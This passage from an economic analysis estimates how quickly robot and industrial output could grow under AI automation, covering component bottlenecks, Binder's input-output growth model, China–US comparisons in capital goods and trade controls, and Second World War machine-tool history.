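Current reducer output would therefore be enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times as many as the world made in 2025. The table gives the corresponding limit for other parts, and how much output would have to rise to build 10 million humanoids.

| Component | Most humanoids a year at present output | Rise needed for 10 million humanoids |
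|---|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 20 times |
| Strain-wave reducers (compact gears for wrists and fingers) | 1 million | 10 times |
| Torque sensors and high-resolution joint sensors | 1.25 million | 8 times |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 7 times |
| Ball screws | 2.5 million | 4 times |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 2.7 times |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 2.2 times |

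The real ceilings are lower, because the calculation assumes that humanoids get every part the world makes. Industrial arms use the same reducers, so if humanoid makers bought them all, arm production would have to stop just when the new factories would need more arms.

Better hands would lower the ceilings further. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies chose similar designs, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. But many jobs in warehouses and light manufacturing don't need such hands, and good software has let robots do precise work with simple grippers.

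Reducer makers can expand more easily than chip makers because they work to tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and don't need clean rooms. Based on present plans, Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. If demand jumped, they think output could plausibly rise by a factor of 10 to 30, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

Such a rise would also require many more of the machines that make reducers, including grinders. Sun (2026), in *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?*, could not confirm that any American company makes precision grinders, or grinders for small gears, in volume. American imports of gear-making machines rose by 77 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, so buyers were already competing for them. Reducer makers could run their existing grinders for longer hours, but that could not raise output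 thirtyfold, so grinder makers would also have to expand very quickly.

### What the world could make by 2030

Denain and Rivière combine these limits into a forecast of yearly output at the end of 2030, again assuming that demand jumps at the end of 2027.

| | Clearly achievable | Plausible | At or beyond the likely limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
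| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The plausible range for humanoids is lower than the 10 to 30 million from the wartime comparison. Companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity, leaving only about two years of production at full speed. Drone production could rise sooner because it depends less on purpose-built factories.

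Going from 200,000 humanoids a year to between 5 and 10 million in three years means doubling output every six to eight months. Part of that speed would come from one-time advantages, such as converting car plants and buying parts from other industries. Without robots that build robots, growth would probably slow once companies had used these up.

### Could car plants make a billion robots a year?

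Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, gives a much higher figure. He estimates that converted car factories could make about a billion humanoids a year, perhaps in under five years. He compares the two products by weight:

90 million cars a year × 1,500 kg = 135 billion kg

135 billion kg × 50% lost in conversion = 67.5 billion kg

67.5 billion kg ÷ 80 kg per robot = about 840 million robots

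Todd rounds this to a billion and presents it as an order-of-magnitude estimate. He doesn't expect a shortage of buyers. He estimates that a thousandfold rise in output would cut the price of a humanoid from about $100,000 to $10,000, and that running one would eventually cost less than a dollar an hour.

The comparison is good evidence that the supply of bulk materials would not limit robot production. Ten million humanoids would weigh 800,000 tonnes, less than 1 per cent of the weight of a year's cars. But weight is a misleading guide to how many robots car factories could make, just as it is for closure. Much of a car is steel panels, large castings, glass and tyres, and a press that stamps doors can't grind the small, precise gears in a robot's joints. At six planetary reducers each, 840 million humanoids would need about 5 billion reducers, roughly 1,700 times present world output.

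An estimate based on floor space gives a lower total, even for final assembly. By Denain and Rivière's figures, a factory can make about as many humanoids as cars in the same area. If every car plant in the world stopped making cars and made humanoids instead, output would be around 80 million humanoids a year, a tenth of Todd's figure.

Besides presses and floor space, the car industry has suppliers that make gears, electric motors, batteries and sensors in huge numbers, and some of their production lines could switch to robot parts. MERICS notes that several Chinese electric-car makers already build robots using batteries, cameras and laser sensors developed for their vehicles. This overlap makes a fast expansion more likely, but it doesn't solve the shortage of precision reducers.

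A reader commenting on Todd's post argues that factories are rarely the bottleneck, because a car plant relies on layers of suppliers that fill a whole region. The reader compares robots to surgical robots and chipmaking equipment, which people still largely build by hand, and expects mass production to take 20 years. The point about suppliers is sound, but the comparison with chipmaking equipment is weaker now that companies have shipped more than 20,000 humanoids in six months and Unitree's G1 costs about €11,650.

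Todd allows for a much slower expansion if car factories can't make robots. If output doubled every year, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take about 17 years. At 30 per cent growth a year, which many large companies have sustained, it would take about 44. He guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to ten times faster than past expansions. For plants run by people, tens of millions of robots a year within five years seems a more reasonable upper estimate than a billion.

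### Who makes the parts

The parts that limit output come from only a few countries. The market shares in this table come from SemiAnalysis (early 2025), MERICS and, for strain-wave reducers, the newsletter The Body Problem.

| Part | Main producers |
|---|---|
| Gearboxes for medium and large industrial robots | Nabtesco (Japan), nearly 60% |
| Strain-wave reducers | Harmonic Drive group (Japan), about 85% |
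| Special ball screws for precise positioning | Schaeffler (Germany), THK and NSK (Japan), together 90% |
| Servo motors | Yaskawa and Panasonic (Japan), Bosch and Siemens (Germany), KUKA (Chinese-owned); Rockwell (United States) has about 7% |
| Rare-earth permanent magnets | China, about 90% |
| Battery cells | China, about 80% |
| Computer modules and training software for AI-controlled robots | Nvidia (United States) |

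Japan's lead in reducers comes from decades of experience. Nabtesco made its first cycloidal gear in 1980, and many customers want a gearbox adapted to their own robot. But China has been catching up. SemiAnalysis reports that Leaderdrive, a Chinese company founded in 2003, has taken 90 per cent of the Chinese market for strain-wave reducers. This figure is hard to reconcile with Harmonic Drive's 85 per cent world share, since China buys more than half of the world's new industrial robots. One of the two figures is probably out of date or uses a narrower definition of the market.

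A Chinese study cited by MERICS grades countries' competitiveness in key components, including motors, reducers, screws and sensors. Japan gets an A, China and Europe a B, and the United States a C, though the United States gets an A for computing and data processing. Chinese robot companies use Nvidia's software and computers, and Unitree was among the first to receive the latest model. But SemiAnalysis found that Unitree's G1 contained no American components, so China can build a humanoid without them, though probably not one with the best available computer.

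### Could China or the United States build robots without trade?

Trade restrictions already affect some of these parts. Since April 2025, exporters in China have needed a licence for each sale of seven rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). These include dysprosium and terbium, which are used in high-performance magnets. In October 2025 China announced wider controls that would also cover goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. It suspended them after talks with Washington and has extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China has also suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic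 metals* (2026). It still bans exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to American military users.

The United States has not yet imposed tariffs aimed specifically at robots. On 28 October 2026 President Trump signed *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (White House, 2026), a proclamation that treats these imports as a threat to national security. It orders talks with trading partners, and tariffs or quotas could follow after 180 days, according to Stan's *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says* (2026). But American duties on metal goods do affect factory equipment. The White House's *Further Adjusting the Tariff Regimes for Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper* records a temporary 15 per cent duty on fixed industrial machinery, set in April 2026. Such a duty makes it more expensive to equip the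 factories that would replace imports.

If all foreign trade stopped, China could probably keep building most kinds of robot. Its own companies already supply more than half of its new industrial robots, and it makes its own magnets, batteries, motors and many of its reducers. It would lose the German and Japanese parts used in the most precise robots, and new computer modules from Nvidia. Robot output would fall at first, especially for the car industry, where foreign brands lead. Raw materials could become a more serious problem. China refines much of the world's copper and cobalt, but SemiAnalysis notes that the copper ore comes largely from Chile and Peru and the cobalt from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. China would have to rely on its stockpiles, recycling and its own mines, and motors and wiring need a lot of copper.

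The United States would have much more difficulty. The White House acknowledges that the country imports most types of robots and industrial machinery. FANUC, Yaskawa and Teradyne have announced investments to expand production there, according to 蕃新聞's *美國評估進口機器人威脅國安* (2026), but assembly plants would soon stop without imported gears, sensors and motors. American industry could supply some of what it would need. Harmonic Drive has a plant in Massachusetts, Rockwell makes servo motors, and several companies make grippers and other robot tools. Core Memory's *This Is Why America Can’t Have Robots And Other Nice Things* describes Westmag, a start-up that expected to make tens of thousands of motors a month within the year. At 30,000 a month, it could supply about 16,000 humanoids a year with 22 motors each, as many humanoids as the whole world made in 2025. The company says this is not enough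 for its customers.

American industry would also struggle to build the machines that make the missing parts. The United States used $11.4 billion worth of machine tools in 2025 and imported $5.8 billion of them, according to Sun. American toolmakers would have to raise output by 63 to 83 per cent to replace the imports, even if demand did not grow. They mostly build everyday mills and lathes, while the most precise machines come from abroad. Shortages of skilled workers, castings and imported components also limit how fast American toolmakers can expand.

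Magnets would probably take longest to replace. SemiAnalysis estimated that high-volume magnet production outside China would take five to ten years to establish. A government might be able to shorten this, since the United States built a synthetic rubber industry in four years after losing most of its natural rubber in the Second World War. Four years would still be a long delay if China's robot output were doubling every year or faster.

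A complete end to trade is less likely than a break between China and the United States alone. After such a break, American companies could still buy robots, reducers and machine tools from Japan and Germany, but would mainly lack magnets and other materials from China. If China then enforced its suspended rules on foreign goods that contain its rare earths, Japanese and German suppliers would face the same shortage. Manufacturers can build motors without rare earths, but those motors are heavier for the same power. The United States and its allies could probably keep making robot arms that are bolted to a factory floor, because these could tolerate much of the extra weight. The weight would be a bigger problem for their humanoids.

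## How quickly could a fully automated industry copy itself?

Denain and Rivière's forecast describes factories that people run. If machines did all the work of making robots, including the mining, smelting, construction and power generation behind it, growth would depend on how long a complete set of mines, mills, factories and power stations took to produce a second set, rather than on hiring. Davidson and Hadshar estimate about a year, using two short calculations. Binder gets a similar answer from a model of American industry with almost 400 sectors. In that model, an economy growing as fast as possible devotes only 1.4 per cent of its output to making robots. Far more goes into machinery, metals and buildings, so a count of robots is a poor guide to how quickly a country could start growing.

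### Two estimates of about a year

Davidson and Hadshar's preferred method compares what factories produce in a year with what they are worth. If a factory worth $1 billion adds $1 billion of value a year, all of it in the form of new factories and machines, it can pay for a copy of itself in a year. They apply this to American manufacturing in 2022, but print the figures as $2.6 billion of value added and $5.4 billion of capital, when they must mean trillions. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* series gives $2.68 trillion for manufacturing that year. Capital of $5.4 trillion is also plausible, since it would be 16 per cent of the $33.7 trillion of private capital, excluding housing, in the bureau's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets*.

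$5.4 trillion ÷ $2.6 trillion a year = about 2.1 years

This division treats new factories as idle until the doubling is complete. If each one started producing as soon as it was ready, capital would grow at a rate of 0.48 a year and double in 1.4 years. If 8 per cent of the capital also wore out each year, the doubling time would rise to 1.7 years.

Davidson and Hadshar make rougher adjustments. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation leaves out wages, which are very roughly half the cost of making physical capital. But automated factories could run day and night, and they think this would outweigh the cost of the robots that replace workers. They then suppose that very capable AI management could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, bringing the estimate down to a year or less. The speedup from AI management is a judgement, and without it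 the estimate would stay closer to two years.

Their other method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, under expert AI direction, might do twice as much in each hour.

$40,000 × 3 × 2 = $240,000 a year

$100,000 per robot ÷ $240,000 a year = 5 months

Davidson and Hadshar think five months is too short, mainly because of the cost of factories. A robot's price covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, since the manufacturer spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots doubled every two years, the industry would have to recover the cost in two years, so each robot's price would have to cover five times as much of it. Even if the robot's whole $100,000 price were factory cost, it would then cost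 $500,000, about what it would earn in two years ($480,000). Doubling in five months would be much harder because companies would have to build new factories in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to one to two years, then shorten it to about a year or less because AI would replace expensive engineers and managers.

They rightly trust this method less than the first. Today's wages reflect a shortage of workers, so each extra robot would earn less as robots became plentiful. A robot can also pay for itself quickly without making the rest of industry grow. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing $30-an-hour labour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks, yet his model economy takes about a year to double. Companies would want to buy such robots as fast as they could get them, but industry would still have to make the steel, machine tools and power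 stations.

Davidson and Hadshar put the doubling time at about a year in some places and "a few years" in others. To support roughly this range, they note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all had periods when their numbers doubled about every two years. Those industries could draw on the rest of the economy for materials, machines and workers, which a whole economy cannot do.

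### How Binder's model works

Manufacturing depends on mines, railways and power stations, but the $5.4 trillion excludes their capital. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) includes them by using input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

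The American government surveys businesses for these tables every five years, and the latest detailed set covers 2017. One entry might give the dollars of aluminium that go into each dollar of aircraft. Other official tables give the machines and buildings that each industry owns and how fast they wear out. Putting these together gives a balance for every product:

output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital + household consumption

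In symbols, this is:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx + c

Here x lists what each sector produces in a year. A gives the materials each sector uses up per dollar of output, such as the coal that goes into steel. D gives the machines and buildings each sector must replace each year, and B gives the total stock of machines and buildings it needs. A sector growing at rate g must add g times its existing stock each year, so g multiplies B. The last term, c, is what households consume.

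To find the fastest possible growth, Binder sets c to zero, so that the economy reinvests everything, and finds the highest g at which every sector still gets the inputs it needs. This is the von Neumann growth rate, named after John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it. Only one mix of sectors can sustain it. If I is the identity matrix, 1/g is the largest eigenvalue of (I − A − D)⁻¹B, and that mix is the corresponding eigenvector.

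An example with two sectors needs no matrices. Suppose that one kind of machine builds machines and another makes steel:

- A machine-builder makes one new machine a year, which takes 2 tonnes of steel.
- A steelmaking machine produces 2 tonnes of steel a year.
- One machine in ten wears out each year.

Every machine-builder therefore needs one steelmaking machine to supply it. With 100 machines, the best mix is 50 of each. Together they make 50 new machines a year, of which 10 replace worn-out ones and 40 add to the stock. The von Neumann growth rate is therefore 0.4 a year, and the stock doubles every 1.7 years. If machine-builders became twice as fast, each would need two steelmaking machines, so the growth rate would rise to 0.57 a year rather than double.

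### Growth rates with today's methods

Binder adds two sectors to the official tables, one making robots and the other running computers. He assumes that a $30,000 robot does the physical work of about four people because it can work around the clock, and that a server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, does the mental work of about 130. He keeps everything else as it was in 2017. The rates below come from his May 2026 revision, which made the robot and computing sectors more realistic and so lowered the rates moderately.

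| Use of plants | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.56 | 1.2 years |
| Full capacity within existing shifts | 0.72 | 1.0 year |
| Around the clock, with stops for maintenance | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Every hour of the year without a stop | 1.26 | 0.55 years |

The last row is a theoretical limit, because tools wear out and furnaces need repairs. Binder expects robots to get somewhere between the last two rows. Even if the robots and computing that replace people cost ten times as much, an economy running around the clock would grow at 0.46 a year and double in 18 months.

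Rapid growth would also use up the best ores and the cheapest oil. To account for this, Binder doubles the capital that mines and wells need and allows for a shift to costlier energy. These changes lower the round-the-clock rate from 0.79 to 0.70. Metals account for very little of the fall. The copper ore mined today is about 0.5 per cent metal, down from 2 per cent in 1900, but growth would hardly change even if copper mines needed two to three times as much equipment. Oil is the bigger problem, because building four times today's capital would use up most of it. The rate would be 0.45 if the economy ran entirely on solar power with four hours of battery storage, at the costs expected for 2030, and 0.50 if it ran on nuclear power. Both figures leave out construction delays.

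Delays reduce the growth rate further because a half-built factory ties up steel and machines that could be producing something. With an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for buildings, the rate falls from 0.70 to 0.59, and the economy doubles every 1.2 years. The average wait is about half the construction time because builders install materials throughout construction, including some just before the factory opens.

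These results allow a rough estimate of how much China's faster construction would speed growth. By Denain and Rivière's figures, a Chinese factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build, so its materials wait about half a year on average. A Western factory takes two years or more, so its materials wait at least a year on average. Before any allowance for mining, Binder's growth rates for those two waits are about 0.66 and 0.59 per year. Faster construction would therefore save only about six weeks per doubling once growth was under way, though it would matter more at the start.

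People would also consume some of the output. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half of what it makes would double every 20 months. Companies now reinvest far less. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Private fixed investment*, American companies spent $202 billion on factory buildings in 2023, about 7 per cent of the value that manufacturing added that year. They spent more on equipment, but much of this only replaced old machines.

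### The fastest-growing economy has a different mix

The mix of industries in Binder's model matters more than the growth rate for a country's starting position. The table compares the American economy's mix with the one that would grow fastest.

| Sector | Share of output now | Share at the fastest growth | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% | 4 times |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% | 16 times |
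| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% | 11 times |
| Fabricated metal products | 1.0% | 6.4% | 6 times |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% | 6 times |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% | 3 times |
| Robot making | – | 1.4% | – |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% | – |

The shares use today's prices, which would change a lot, so Binder regards the increases as more informative. Robots' small share follows from his assumptions. If one cheap robot can replace four workers, the presses, furnaces, cranes and buildings an economy needs are worth far more than the robots needed to operate them. More expensive robots would make up a larger share, but machinery and construction would still have to expand enormously.

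This weakens the case for treating installed robots as the main measure of a head start. In Binder's fast-growing economy, machinery output is worth about twelve times robot output. A country with many robots may well have a large machinery industry too, as China does, but of the two, the machinery industry would matter more. South Korea, for example, has the highest robot density, but many of its robots make cars and electronics. Those robots would be much less useful for starting a physical takeoff than the same number in plants that make machine tools.

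### Why the first doubling takes longest

The simple two-sector economy can illustrate the effect of a poor mix of machines. Suppose some of a country's 100 machines can only fill bottles, and people still want bottled goods. The country replaces the bottling machines as they wear out and uses every additional machine to build machines or make steel.

| Starting mix of 100 machines | Years to reach 200 | Years to reach 400 | Years to reach 800 |
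|---|---|---|---|
| 50 machine-builders, 50 steelmakers | 1.7 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| 35 machine-builders, 35 steelmakers, 30 bottlers | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| 20 machine-builders, 20 steelmakers, 60 bottlers | 4.0 | 6.4 | 8.4 |

All three countries start with the same number of machines and use the same methods, and their growth rates gradually converge. But the third country makes only 20 new machines in its first year, and half of those replace old ones. Its first doubling takes four years, its second takes 2.4 years and its third takes 2.0 years.

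Binder's transition model does the same for the real American economy, using 71 broad sectors. A planner decides each sector's output and investment, given the plants that already exist, and cannot let household consumption fall below today's level. Binder tracks energy output because every industry needs energy and its supply is slow to expand.

| | Years until energy output doubles | Years until it quadruples | Years until it is 8 times as large |
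|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants used as now | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Labour replaced at a cost, plants used as now | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Labour replaced at a cost, plants used around the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Machinery and metal output double within months. Both start from a low level, so the planner can raise them quickly by running existing plants harder and giving those industries most of the new equipment. Energy grows more slowly because it is already a large part of the economy, which leaves less spare output to redirect into expanding it, and because power stations need a lot of capital for each dollar of electricity. The planner has to enlarge the industries that make turbines, transformers and steel before they can expand the power supply. Once those industries are big enough, the next doubling takes only 1.4 to 1.9 years.

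An average construction delay of about four to six months lengthens the first doubling in the fastest case from 2.4 years to about four. Binder therefore expects energy output to double in about four years and to double again in another two. His simpler model, in which investors divert part of today's output to a separate automated sector, gives a similar first doubling time of about five years.

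Extra saving can ease the early limit but not remove it. With an average delay of half a year, an economy that invests 30 per cent of its output needs 5.3 years to double its energy supply, and one that invests 50 per cent needs 4.3 years. Above about 70 per cent, more saving makes no difference, because the machinery and construction industries can't absorb the investment any faster.

Scrapping surplus capital barely helps either. It saves a few months at most, even if the planner could recover an unrealistically large share of the components. Letting people postpone purchases of durable goods such as furniture has a negligible effect, since such goods make up less than 2 per cent of consumption.

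The model optimistically assumes a planner who knows years in advance which sectors will run short. Real companies would build too many plants of one kind and too few of another. They might also hesitate to invest until they were sure the robots worked. On the other hand, the model starts from the economy of 2017. If companies built many more power stations, data centres and automated factories before AI could do all the work, part of the transition would already be complete.

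### China and the United States in capital goods

China's industry looks much more like the fast-growing mix than America's does. The table gives approximate 2024 figures, except for American machine-tool output, which is for 2025 and comes from Sun's estimates of how much that output would have to rise to replace imports.

| | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine tools made | about $28 billion | $7–9 billion | 3 to 4 |
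| Crude steel | 1,005 million tonnes | 80 million tonnes | 13 |
| Electricity generated | 10,000 terawatt-hours | 4,400 terawatt-hours | 2.3 |
| New generating capacity | 430 gigawatts | 50 gigawatts | 9 |
| Cement | 1,800 million tonnes | 90 million tonnes | 20 |

China's lead is greatest in basic materials. If the American economy stayed the same size but switched to Binder's fastest-growing mix, it would need eleven times its present output of primary metals. China already makes 13 times as much steel as the United States, in an economy about two-thirds as large at market exchange rates. It exported around 110 million tonnes in 2024, more than the United States produced. In a physical takeoff, the Chinese government could direct those exports to domestic factories and power stations without taking steel from existing Chinese users.

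China's lead in machine tools is smaller and harder to interpret. Chinese tools are often cheaper, so the gap in numbers is probably wider than the gap in value. China also buys many of its most precise machines from Japan and Germany, and would struggle to make the best reducers and bearings without those machines. The United States depends on the same two countries even more, since imports meet about half of its demand. If trade continued, Japanese and German machine-tool industries would also be part of America's starting base. That would narrow China's lead in machine tools more than its lead in steel and cement.

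China's lead in construction is about twenty to one measured by cement output, but only about six to one measured by employment. Much of the difference arises because China has put a great deal of concrete into flats, roads and railways. Its cement output has fallen by about a quarter since 2020 as its property market has shrunk, leaving idle kilns, cranes and crews that could be used to put up factory buildings. However, crews that pour concrete for flats can't install a rolling mill, and specialist installers would be much scarcer.

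China's lead in present output is smallest in electricity, which is also the slowest sector to expand in Binder's model. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he identifies energy production as the tightest bottleneck with current technology. The pace of building is therefore a better guide than present output. China doubled its electricity output between 2012 and 2024, while America's grew by less than a tenth. Patel, a technology podcast host, estimates that China produces 20 times as much solar equipment a year as America. Solar panels generate much less electricity per gigawatt over a year than nuclear plants, so China's 430 new gigawatts will add less electricity than one might expect. But most of America's new capacity is solar too, so the nine-to-one ratio is a fair comparison.

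Doubling China's electricity supply would take more than twice as much equipment as doubling America's. Even relative to that larger task, China has over five times as much steel as America and currently builds power stations about four times as fast. Its first doubling would therefore probably take less than the 2.4 to 4.3 years in Binder's American model. How much less is uncertain, because Binder could not find reliable Chinese data, and the physical quantities in the table can't replace full input-output tables.

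Binder nevertheless expects the von Neumann growth rate itself to be somewhat higher in China, because Chinese production uses more labour. Fully automating a factory that makes the same goods with more workers and fewer machines requires extra robots, which are cheap, but less of the other equipment, which takes longer to reproduce. American history supports the argument. Binder applied his method to US tables going back to 1947 and found that the rate has more than halved since, as companies replaced workers with costly machinery. At the prices of an automated economy, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers could be a better design than a 2017 mill with five.

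The argument may apply less to the newest Chinese factories, which have also moved towards fewer workers and more machines. It also concerns production methods, which other countries could copy. In Binder's less detailed comparison of rich countries, Germany has a rate of only 0.39 a year, Japan 0.50, the United States 0.54 and France 0.68. Germany comes last despite its large machinery industry because the von Neumann rate depends on how much capital a country's production methods need, not on what it makes now. That industry would shorten Germany's transition, and German companies could later adopt methods that need less capital.

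### How far can the results be trusted?

Binder's figures assume that production methods stay as they were in 2017, which is surely wrong for an economy full of capable AI. He argues that this assumption makes his growth rates too low. Factories would no longer need offices, canteens or driver's cabs, and removing these raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year in a version with short construction delays. Companies could also bring average plants closer to the best ones and build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since machines that last 30 years would make little sense in an economy that doubles every year. With these changes and some older, more labour-intensive methods, Binder's central estimate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, a doubling every four to eight months.

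That estimate has much weaker support than the one based on 2017 methods. Binder based the limits on cheaper machines on engineering judgements by the AI model Claude, not measurements. Companies would also have to design and test the new equipment before they could build much of it, so the higher rates apply mainly to later doublings. Whatever AI might invent, the first doubling would have to rely largely on existing plants and methods.

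Broad sectors can hide narrow shortages, which is a harder problem. The transition model treats machinery as a single product, so a factory that makes tractors adds to the same supply as one that makes gear grinders. The planner never runs out of grinders as long as there is enough machinery in total. Even the model with 398 sectors uses figures for capital per dollar of output from only about 70 industries. It would not show the shortage of reducers that Denain and Rivière expect, or a shortage of the machines that make advanced chips.

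Chips are probably the most serious potential bottleneck, because chip plants take years to build and depend on a handful of suppliers. Binder doubts that chips would hold back growth for long, because they make up a small part of the capital a growing economy needs, and companies could compensate for long waits by starting many plants at once. But he accepts that his broad sectors may hide the problem. Robots could also use older kinds of chip, which many more factories can make.

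Coarser data can make growth look slower. When Binder repeated the American calculation with 45 sectors, the growth rate with free labour was 0.54, compared with 0.61 in the detailed model. His explanation is that averaging hides the industries that need the least capital. This is reassuring about the long-run rate, but much less so about the first few years. One missing type of machine could stop a whole production line in that period, so the transition times are better read as a lower limit.

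Some jobs might also be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers released from the other nineteen could take it on, and output could grow twentyfold, or more than four doublings, before labour ran short. This assumes that the released workers could learn the remaining jobs in time. If those jobs were installing and repairing precision machines, labour would run short much earlier, because training takes years and a growing industry would need more installers from the start.

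Grilo (2026) raises a different objection in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*. He accepts that Binder has shown an industrial explosion to be possible, but thinks the analysis provides very little evidence about how likely it is. He is right that input-output tables can't show whether AI will learn every industrial job or whether governments will allow companies to use it. Binder partly agrees, writing in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right. But he rejects the idea that shortages of materials or slow construction would keep growth low even with full automation.

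Binder argues that political restraint would be unstable, because a country that banned the robots would watch its rivals grow rich and well armed, and an agreement would have to bind every country able to import robots and AI. This is a reasonable argument about the long run, but adoption could still be delayed for several years while governments argue, regulators test the machines and companies learn to use them. Binder calls a few years of slow adoption a rounding error beside the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, but they would matter a great deal when comparing countries. Given his transition times, a country that started four years before its rival would have doubled its energy output by the time the rival began, and would need only about two more years to double it again.

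## Did the country with more machines win earlier industrial races?

In two earlier industrial races, starting with more machines did not secure a lasting lead. Germany had slightly more machine tools than the United States on the eve of the Second World War, but by 1944 American factories were producing two and a half times as many arms as German ones. Japan had about six times as many industrial robots as China in 2010, but by 2016 it had fewer than China. These races are only a rough test of how much the starting stock matters, because a count of machines misses much of what each country started with, and people still did most of the work.

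### Machine tools in Germany and the United States

*Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom* (Ristuccia and Tooze, 2013) compares German and American metalworking machinery, including presses and shears as well as machine tools. The German figures come from unpublished government censuses of 1935 and 1938 and from less detailed wartime data, and the American figures from a trade magazine's five-yearly factory surveys.

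| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Machines in 1930 | 702,000 | 1,048,000 |
| Machines in 1938 (Germany) and January 1940 (US) | 990,000 | 941,000 |
| Machines in January 1945 | 1,565,000 | 1,518,000 |
| Metalworking output in 1939 (1929 = 100) | 160 | 83 |
| Metalworking output in 1944 (1929 = 100) | 325 | 382 |

Germany's stock of machines grew by 41 per cent in the 1930s because of rearmament, while America's shrank by 10 per cent in the Depression. The German machines were also newer. In 1938 a third were less than eight years old, whereas at the end of 1939 only 29 per cent of American machines were less than ten years old.

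The United States and Germany used the same kinds of machines in different proportions. In 1930 American industry had about twice as many production grinders per worker as Germany and five times as many broaching machines, which cut a shape by pulling a toothed tool through or across the metal. Germany then bought much of the equipment it had lacked, and by 1938 had closed half the gap in grinders.

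Germany also led in arms at first. Harrison's *Resource mobilization for World War II* (1988) reproduces estimates by Raymond Goldsmith, a former official of the US War Production Board. The figures are in billions of dollars a year at 1944 American prices.

| | Germany | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1935–39, yearly average | 2.4 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| 1940 | 6 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 1941 | 6 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
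| 1942 | 8.5 | 20 | 11.5 |
| 1943 | 13.5 | 38 | 14 |
| 1944 | 17 | 42 | 16 |

American arms output was a quarter of Germany's in 1940 and more than twice Germany's in 1942. But Germany had started earlier, so total American output since 1935 did not pass Germany's until 1943. By then Germany had overrun much of Europe.

### Why similar stocks produced such different results

American metalworking output rose 4.6-fold between 1939 and 1944, but the number of machines rose by only 61 per cent. To find out where the growth came from, Ristuccia and Tooze used a standard formula:

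growth in output = 0.3 × growth in machines + 0.7 × growth in labour + remainder

Between 1929 and 1944, American output grew by 282 per cent, machines by 36 per cent and labour by 133 per cent. Machines account for 4 per cent of the growth in output, labour for 33 per cent, and other factors, such as longer production runs, better methods and heavier use of each machine, for the remaining 63 per cent. In Germany, machines account for 17 per cent and these other factors for 45 per cent.

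The formula works best for small changes and exaggerates the remainder when output triples or quadruples. Compounding the same growth rates instead reduces the remainder to about half of American growth and a third of German growth. Extra machines still account for only 7 per cent of the growth in the United States, compared with 21 per cent in Germany.

American factories produced 1.8 times as much per machine as German factories in 1929–30, and about 2.6 times as much by 1944. One likely reason is that they ran their machines for longer. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), an official study of the effects of Allied bombing, found that much of German industry worked a single shift throughout the war. *Labor in the War*, a US government publication, called for American factories to use every available machine 24 hours a day, seven days a week.

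That was only a goal, but the workforce figures are consistent with it. In 1930 American metalworking had slightly fewer workers per machine than Germany's, and by 1945 it had nearly 50 per cent more. Workers per machine is only a rough guide to the number of shifts, since many of those workers assembled products by hand. Still, the change fits Binder's finding that running plants around the clock would shorten the first doubling of energy output by almost two years.

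Germany's large stock of machines helped its industry survive bombing, even when the extra machines did not raise output. The Bombing Survey found that factories could fairly easily replace damaged machines with others that had been standing idle or running only part of the day.

The United States also spent its money more selectively. Its total stock grew by about 60 per cent in five years, but the number of thread grinders rose almost eightfold, and the numbers of gear shapers and of honing and lapping machines, which give metal parts a very fine finish, rose more than sixfold. Ristuccia and Tooze call these bottleneck tools, because factories could not have made more engines and vehicles without them. Germany bought many cheap general-purpose lathes. By 1945 it had nearly three times as many of the most common type per worker as the United States, but less than a third as many of the complex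 automatic lathes that machine several parts at once.

Prices suggest that the average American machine was also more capable. American machines bought during the war cost nearly three times as much as German ones at the exchange rate of the time, and the choice of more expensive types explains less than a fifth of the difference. Shortages pushed up American prices, and the German prices may leave out motors and attachments, but Ristuccia and Tooze think the American machines were probably also larger, faster and more powerful. Counts of machines don't measure these differences, and neither do counts of robot arms.

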